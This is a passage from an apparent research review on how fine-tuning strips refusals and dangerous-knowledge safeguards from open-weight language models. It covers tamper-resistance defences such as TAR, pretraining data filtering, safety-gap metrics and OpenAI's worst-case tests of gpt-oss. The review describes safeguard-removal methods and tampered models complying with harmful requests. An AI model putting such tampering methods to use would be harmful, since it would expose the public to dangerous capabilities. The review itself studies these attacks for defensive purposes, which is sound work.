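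Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, measured it every 100 steps and averaged the score over the whole run. The average therefore reflects when a safeguard fails. If the first model's score drops from 0.72 to 0.156 at step 50, its average is 0.21, but if the drop comes at step 400, the average is 0.61. Scores taken only at the start and end would be the same in both cases.

A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR came last of the eleven models tested. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its safety score averaged 0.917, but its ability score averaged only 0.144. Guessing at random among four options would give a safety score of about 0.75, so this model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

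The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret, because a model also counts as safer when it simply doesn't know the answers. A model with the same accuracy, a, on the dangerous and the general questions would score a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent accuracy but 0.16 at 80 per cent. This may partly explain why a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher (0.334) than one with 4 billion (0.284). Each test also had only 100 questions, too few to separate close scores.

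### Refusals in 21 open-weight models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the data-mining conference KDD, measured refusals rather than knowledge. The researchers changed 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, two of which imitate well-meant fine-tuning. An automated judge then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

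For each model and each kind of change, the researchers tried many variations and kept the one with the most harmful result. They considered only variations in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In one case without this limit, the variation with the highest harmfulness score reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent. A model weakened this much may agree to every request but give little practical help.

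Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Their averages over the malicious kinds of change were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so the result doesn't depend on a single kind of change. Tampering didn't cause all of the harmfulness, however, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone changed it.

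Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. A second kind of change, which the researchers tried only on the Qwen models, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.89. The results give no evidence that size alone protects a model, though the models tested are far smaller than the trillion-parameter models some companies now release.

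Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the results differed between the two main families. Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after tampering than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across malicious changes with post-training and 0.84 without it. Post-trained Llama 3 models were usually more harmful than their base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

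The harmfulness score depends on both whether a model answers and how well it answers. The tampered Llama models refused about as often with post-training as without it, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers, so their higher scores don't mean that safety training backfired. In the Qwen family, the lower scores came partly from more refusals and partly from worse answers. A developer who improves a model's general helpfulness may therefore also make it more harmful once the refusals are gone.

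### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, the defence that came last in Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, tries to prepare a model for tampering before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is training that scrambles the model's internal values when it reads text on the subject. Then they repeat the following steps hundreds of times:

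1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for a short time, as someone removing the safeguard would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how well the attempt worked.
3. Calculate which change to the original weights would have made it work less well.
4. Calculate which change would preserve the original model's behaviour on harmless text.
5. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy. This is the outer loop.

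If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attempt, the training minimises

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low when a simulated attempt fails, and the average is over different attempts. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing the model's internal values on that text from what they were after the first safeguard. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ability.

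The third step is the difficult one because attack(θ) is the result of many training steps, and tracing the effect of θ through all of them may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the simulated attempt as a fixed shift d, so that attack(θ) = θ + d, and updates θ using the slope of L_TR at θ + d. This shortcut ignores that a different θ would have led to a different d.

The choice of L_TR matters too. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attempt, but the fine-tuning then recovered. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens, worked better. The tampered copy kept spreading its predictions this way when continuing a dangerous text, and the simulated attempts eventually failed from beginning to end.

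The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent. It compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a model. The "after" columns are averages over up to 26 attempts to restore the knowledge.

| Correct answers | No defence | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
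| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing. However, TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also protected less reliably against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those in the simulations.

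TAR's results were much weaker for refusals than for dangerous knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation-quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The modest gain on refusals is the better guide to what TAR could do for long-context safety training.

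### The dispute over durability

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed that the defence could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested that claim, along with an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used kinds of fine-tuning that the two defences were supposed to withstand, and still found that small differences in the test could reverse the result.

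The results differed partly because of chance. The original TAR report described three attempts to recover biosecurity knowledge, of which two failed completely and one partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues repeated each attempt five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. The published results fell within the range they found, but for each of the three attempts, the best of the five runs brought the model above 60 per cent accuracy, close to the undefended model. Someone trying to remove a defence needs only one success, and if a single attempt works 30 per cent of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will work 83 per cent of the time.

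The format of the questions also affected the result. The first released TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the standard biosecurity test, which made the knowledge seem gone. It scored more than 45 per cent when the questions were in its usual chat format and a person or another model read its written answers. A second release fixed this problem but often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

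The next table shows what else changed in the two TAR models, before any tampering.

| | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the model's loss of ability with multiple-choice questions, where its score fell by about ten points. On problems where it had to write out a solution, its performance nearly collapsed. The defence for one safeguard also weakened another, making the model more willing to fulfil harmful requests of other kinds.

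Casper and colleagues find a similar gap across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best defences last only several hundred steps. The difference in units could explain part of this gap, since one step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make about 313 steps. But it can't explain the gap for TAR, whose figure of 5,000 was already in steps.

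The two sides now disagree less. The revised TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps and thanks several of its critics for useful discussions. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make a safeguard harder to remove in some cases. They compare this to the rating of a safe, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful because it states its limits, and they want developers to state the limits of their defences too.

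Tamirisa and colleagues also aim to stop only attackers who will not spend a large share of what it would cost to train a new model. The remaining disagreement is about whether the added cost is high enough to matter, which Casper and colleagues doubt. They point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be to find suitable training data.

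The cost of removing a safeguard matters even less when the modified model can be copied. If removal costs 50 dollars and a thousand people download the result, that is five cents per person. Raising the cost deters people more when each of them has to repeat the work, for instance because each wants a model for a different narrow purpose.

Newer defences have not worked much better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two post-trained models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious changes within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning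 conference ICML, reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning can also fail without any retraining.

### Accidental loss of safeguards

Honest operators, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes, can also weaken the model's refusals by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report of this effect in Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers trained on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety fell more for some types of harm than for others, so an operator who checked only one or two types could miss the damage. Carelessly chosen training settings could make the damage worse.

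*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same loss of safeguards in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on school maths, film reviews or code. The loss was greater when the data also contained harmful examples, which an operator might miss in a large collection of customer messages.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that more passes through the training data generally made models better at their new task but less safe. With deliberately harmful data, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5 per cent to nearly 100. Maths and code data produced a milder version of the same trend. Four protective training methods delayed the loss of safety considerably, but none stopped it. An operator who keeps training for a small gain in accuracy may therefore make the model less safe. Testing both refusals and performance on the new task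 after each pass would show when to stop.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes mixing safety examples into the new training data as common practice. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the data is often harmless in content but causes weight changes that weaken safety, so its method selects training examples by the weight changes they cause. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds the worst damage in the middle and later layers, which fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the later layers. Its method tries to keep the internal patterns behind refusals stable during training.

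The developer of an open-weight model can't impose any of these methods, so it has to strengthen the model before release. Such defences seem to help more when fine-tuning is harmless than when someone is determined to remove the safeguards. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning brought the undefended Llama 3 8B to an average harmfulness of 0.35. A version with a defence called CRL reached 0.26 and had about the same general ability. After malicious changes, both versions averaged 0.85.

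The researchers also ran a weaker test, with less training and only a small share of harmful examples, which is closer to what might happen to a careless operator. A defence called Booster reduced harmfulness after this test from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers had tuned Booster's settings against this kind of test, so an operator with different data might see less benefit.

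### Long inputs after fine-tuning

None of these studies measured refusals over long inputs. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and Hossain and colleagues judged safety by the models' answers to short requests. Huang and colleagues trained models on long safety examples, but they measured the benefit immediately afterwards, not after further fine-tuning for another purpose. No published study appears to have tested whether long-context safety training survives fine-tuning.

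No experiment seems to have tested whether extending a model's context window weakens its refusals. Extension usually involves further training on long texts, so it might erode refusals in the same way as other harmless fine-tuning. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) describes how to extend the context windows of 8-billion-parameter models to 1, 2 and 4 million tokens while keeping their scores competitive on standard tests. It states that the work doesn't address safety alignment. An operator who adopted such a model for its long window would not know whether it still refused as often as the original.

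It is hard to predict what a test would find. Fine-tuning on short texts might leave a model's behaviour over long inputs mostly unchanged, because the training includes no long inputs. But a model has usually seen far fewer long safety examples than short ones, so fine-tuning might erase what it learned from the long ones first. However, the long examples in Huang and colleagues' study also helped against short attacks, which suggests that refusals of long and short attacks depend on some of the same weights and would weaken together.

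An experiment could settle the first question by extending the clean test of input length, in which two copies of a model learn to refuse the same requests, one from short inputs and the other from long ones. Both copies would get the same amount of ordinary training on long inputs. The researchers would then fine-tune each copy on short harmless data, on long harmless data and, under controlled conditions, with an established tampering test of limited strength. They would repeat every run several times, since Qi and colleagues showed how much results can vary by chance.

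At regular intervals, the researchers would give both copies harmful requests in inputs of different lengths. These could range from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, as in Hadeliya and colleagues' study, if the model's context window allows it. Some of the surrounding text should be on the same subject as the request, because Lu and colleagues found that unrelated text can hide much of the danger. The researchers would also need to measure false refusals and performance on harmless tasks at each length.

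Let A(L, t) be the percentage of safe answers from the copy with long training minus the percentage from the copy with short training, at input length L after t steps of fine-tuning. The share of the benefit that survives is then

A(L, t) / A(L, 0).

Suppose one copy's rate of safe answers at 64,000 tokens falls from 80 to 55 per cent after fine-tuning, while the other's falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The first copy's advantage has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If safe answers to short requests fell from 98 to 95 per cent, an operator who tested only short requests would miss most of the loss.

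The experiment would need many requests, because the advantage may be no larger than the 4 to 5 points in Huang and colleagues' comparison. To tell whether half of it had survived, researchers would have to detect a difference of about 2 points. If answers split evenly between safe and unsafe, and each copy gets separate requests, about 5,000 requests per copy at each length would bring the standard error of the difference down to 1 point. Giving both copies the same requests should reduce the number needed.

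The question about context windows needs a simpler test. Researchers would measure refusals before the extension, after the training on long texts and after any later instruction training, using only inputs that fit the original window. Comparing the three results would show which stage, if any, reduced refusals. Anyone who extends a model and saves a copy at each stage can run this test without further training.

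If fine-tuning on harmless data erased the benefit of long-context safety training, operators would need to add long safety examples to their own training data. Few could write thousands of these themselves, so the developer would have to publish its examples with the weights.

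## Experiments on leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Refusal training, including training on long safety examples, leaves that knowledge in place. In experiments, filtered models have resisted fine-tuning far better than models trained to suppress what they had learned. But a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the input, and a long context window can hold a lot of it.

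### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Suppose a model knows 5,000 facts about a dangerous subject but refuses to discuss them. Someone who fine-tunes it to answer questions about 100 of these facts will probably get the other 4,900 too, because the training mainly changes the model's willingness to answer. If the model never learned the facts, the same training teaches it only roughly those 100. To add the rest, the person must find them, turn them into training text and pay for the extra training.

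Real filters miss some dangerous text, and a model may work out part of what was removed from related material. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that a filter had approved.

### A filter for biological knowledge

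In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training data. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without it.

The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any text with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data, which clears about 92 per cent of documents with little computation. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier needed about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model.

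O'Brien and colleagues made little use of the second stage. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed every document that the keyword search flagged, or 8.4 per cent of the total. In one version, they used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the final 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledge that the filter removed many harmless documents.

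To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

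The filtered models scored at about chance level on the harder version. Their results on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes harmful material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences did.

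Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the text wasn't about biology, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. The models with circuit breaking evidently still had the knowledge, while the filtered ones had little to recover. If an operator such as a hospital uses a filtered model, ordinary fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

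Filtering did less well than circuit breaking when the input contained 16 sample questions with answers, and combining the two gave the best protection overall. The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training text, but this often made the filtered models score higher on the test, possibly because it familiarised them with the vocabulary.

The fine-tuning stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much training would fully restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at only about 50 dollars, if suitable training data already exist. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless test and its datasets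 cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, but a person who downloads somebody else's dataset, or a model already trained on it, avoids that expense.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the input

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use information that they had never learned but that was supplied in the input. Another model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the input included the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences held up when models were fine-tuned and then tested with the abstract.

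Filtering therefore does little against someone who already has the right document. That person doesn't have to change the weights and could paste the document into a conversation, even with a carefully run public chatbot. An agent with a search tool might find the document without help.

A larger context window makes this weakness more serious. Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' totals, the scientific documents in the fine-tuning experiment averaged roughly 6,200 tokens. A window of 2,048 tokens would hold about a third of one document. *Apertus 1.5*, a technical report by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), describes an open model from Swiss public institutions with a window of 262,144 tokens, four times that of its predecessor. That window would hold about 42 of the documents, and a window of a million tokens would hold about 160.

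If a model has a long context window, the user can give it a whole collection of papers, and the model can find the relevant passages, compare the papers and combine their results. With a short window, the user has to find the passage that contains the answer, which may take some of the expertise that the model lacks. Changing to another subject requires different documents but no further training.

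The experiment shows only that filtered models can look up an answer in a short text. A dangerous project would require them to judge conflicting results and fill in details that scientific papers leave out, which a model without the background knowledge might do badly. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This is a good reason to expect little added danger from a single abstract, but it is less convincing for 160 papers, which a model can process much faster than a novice can. Testing filtered models on tasks that require many documents would show how much of their disadvantage remains.

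A filtered model therefore still needs to refuse harmful requests about material in its input, and how well it learns to do so may depend on how the developer filtered the data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents, then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse medical questions. After token removal, the model refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. After document removal, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

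Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, its refusals might weaken when a long input explains the subject and makes it familiar. They did not test this, but it would be worth testing in experiments on long-context safety training.

### Filtering at different model sizes

The experiments that followed in 2026 used smaller language models than O'Brien and colleagues, so they don't show how filtering would work in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But several compared models of different sizes and found that filtering had a larger effect in bigger ones.

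Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering made a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else.

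Roland and colleagues also developed an alternative to training a separate filtered model for every purpose. Their method directs most of what a model learns about a subject, such as virology, into a small module that the developer can later delete. One training run approximated five differently filtered models with a fifth of the compute. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. With the module deleted, the model resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model did, though Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the missing ability in either model.

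A filtered model that starts further behind an unfiltered one doesn't necessarily need more fine-tuning to catch up. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. The table shows how many tokens each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The experiment used RMU, the method for removing knowledge after pretraining, in addition to document filtering.

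| Tokens needed to catch up | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 170,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering and DETER | 390,000 | 470,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

DETER uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. At the largest model size, catching up took about 20 times as many tokens as it did with filtering alone. DETER had almost no effect on the prediction of general text, but it damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, slightly more than filtering did.

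The 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering are about one three-thousandth of the number that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The difference probably has much to do with what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, but answering specialised questions requires particular facts. The models and filters also differed, so neither figure can be taken as the number of tokens needed to undo filtering in general.

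Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering could be undone cheaply in protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and left out proteins from viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost 47 to 79 dollars in computing time. Larger models cost more to restore and needed more fine-tuning data, even as a share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share, so it is too early to say whether filters become relatively harder to undo as models grow.

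### Where filtering has helped little

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked poorly against simpler tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, and against some narrow scientific topics.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and learned from a small part of the training text, while a model can pick up an attitude from many kinds of writing without needing such facts. Two studies they discuss found that filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training, perhaps because the models had been trained on fewer examples of what they were supposed to avoid. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from one of those studies, the filtered versions were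 not consistently more resistant. Removing examples of compliance is therefore not enough to make a model refuse reliably.

The evidence on narrow topics comes from biological models. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses tests of how well this worked. According to the study's summary on the Scale Labs website, fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge in some cases, and the model's internal values may already have held useful signals about it. A model can evidently learn something about excluded sequences from general patterns in DNA.

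OpenAI also removed some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers say they reused the filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. After training both models further so that they would not refuse, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

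Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. However, the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving biology data, and a model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn it. The result is weaker evidence about a filter that removes nearly everything on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers who mention filtering have not given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another did not.

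The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes data filtering as an additional layer of defence and says that most of the effective safeguards come after pretraining, because harm often depends on context. This approach suits a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce the later safeguards and so has more reason to filter thoroughly.

Thorough filtering also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026) warns that the same methods would let a government or company suppress information it disliked, and that altering public datasets could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the filter's rules would let outsiders check what it removes, but a detailed list of dangerous documents could help people find them.

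### The overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, and defenders often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Much of the skill also comes from ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. Casper and colleagues list abilities whose harmful and beneficial uses are closely connected as an open problem for filtering.

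Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, but they treated it as one subject, represented by research papers, and measured how well models predicted similar papers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of the field's literature. It does not show that a developer can remove attack skills and leave defensive ones. Their modules could partly solve this problem, since a developer could reserve the cybersecurity module for vetted defenders, but defenders who rely on the public weights would still lose its help.

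Constantin reported that Moonshot decided to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which could provide a more realistic test. Outsiders could compare how well that model and K3 find, exploit and repair software flaws. The comparison should include tasks in which the model receives a whole code base and technical manuals, because a model that programs well may be able to work out from these much of what a filter removed.

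## Assessments of released models by developers and governments

Developers usually test an open-weight model in the form they publish, with its refusals intact. These tests are suitable for operators who will keep the safeguards, but the risk of a release depends on what the model can do after someone removes them. For this reason, OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. The US and British governments have published detailed assessments of newer and stronger open-weight models, but only in their unmodified form.

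### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a way to measure how much a model's safeguards conceal. Ideally, they would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two simpler measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

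Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model fulfils. The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes its safeguards, its accuracy on the knowledge questions stays the same but it complies with 95 per cent of harmful requests, so its score is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63. A test of the published version alone would have given a danger score 19 times lower than the score without safeguards.

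The table gives the biology results for five Llama 3 models before and after one kind of harmful fine-tuning.

| Llama model | Accuracy, before | Compliance, before | Accuracy, after | Compliance, after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57% | 2% | 57% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 67% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 82% | 78% | 0.49 |
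| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 85% | 80% | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' knowledge, but it made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* concludes that the safety gap between the original and fine-tuned versions widens as models grow. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception because it complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests even before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase.

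The exception also shows why the gap is a poor measure of danger. A model released with no safeguards would have a gap of zero. The score after modification is more useful for release decisions. In the Llama family, it rose steadily with size, from 0.33 for the smallest model to 0.68 for the largest.

Even that score depends on how hard the testers try. Another kind of change raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance to 98 per cent and its score to 0.73, above the 0.68 of the largest model, which is 50 times its size. The researchers could not get the same change to work well on the largest model, so 0.68 is probably too low.

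The multiplication also has weaknesses. A model that knew nothing but answered every request would still score about 0.25, because it would guess about one in four multiple-choice answers correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Harmful fine-tuning also made the models' written answers worse, which the multiple-choice test did not detect. On ordinary trivia questions, the quality score fell from 80 to 58 per cent for the smallest Llama model but only from 97 to 92 per cent for the largest.

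Fine-tuning on examples in which every answer was safe also removed most refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model then complied with 86 per cent of the harmful biology requests.

Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test soon afterwards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

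In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to estimate what a skilled group could achieve with a computing budget of at least a million dollars if it could not train a comparable model from scratch.

They judged the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

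One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A developer that tested only the published version would have learned that its refusals worked, but not how well the model could answer without them.

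This was one of four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. Modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of them and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin.

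The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version outperformed o3. In simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these results mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

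OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot use its internal training methods to repeat the work.

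Another objection is that the comparison goes out of date, but the release is permanent. Stronger open-weight models have since appeared, so gpt-oss now adds less to what people can already do. But its own abilities may be greater than OpenAI measured. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple tools, and that someone might gain more by training the model on the material OpenAI had filtered out. Better data and tools can make the same weights more dangerous years after release.

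The comparison is also a weak basis for later decisions. If developers accept any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open-weight model, ten successive releases could raise the level by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

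### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

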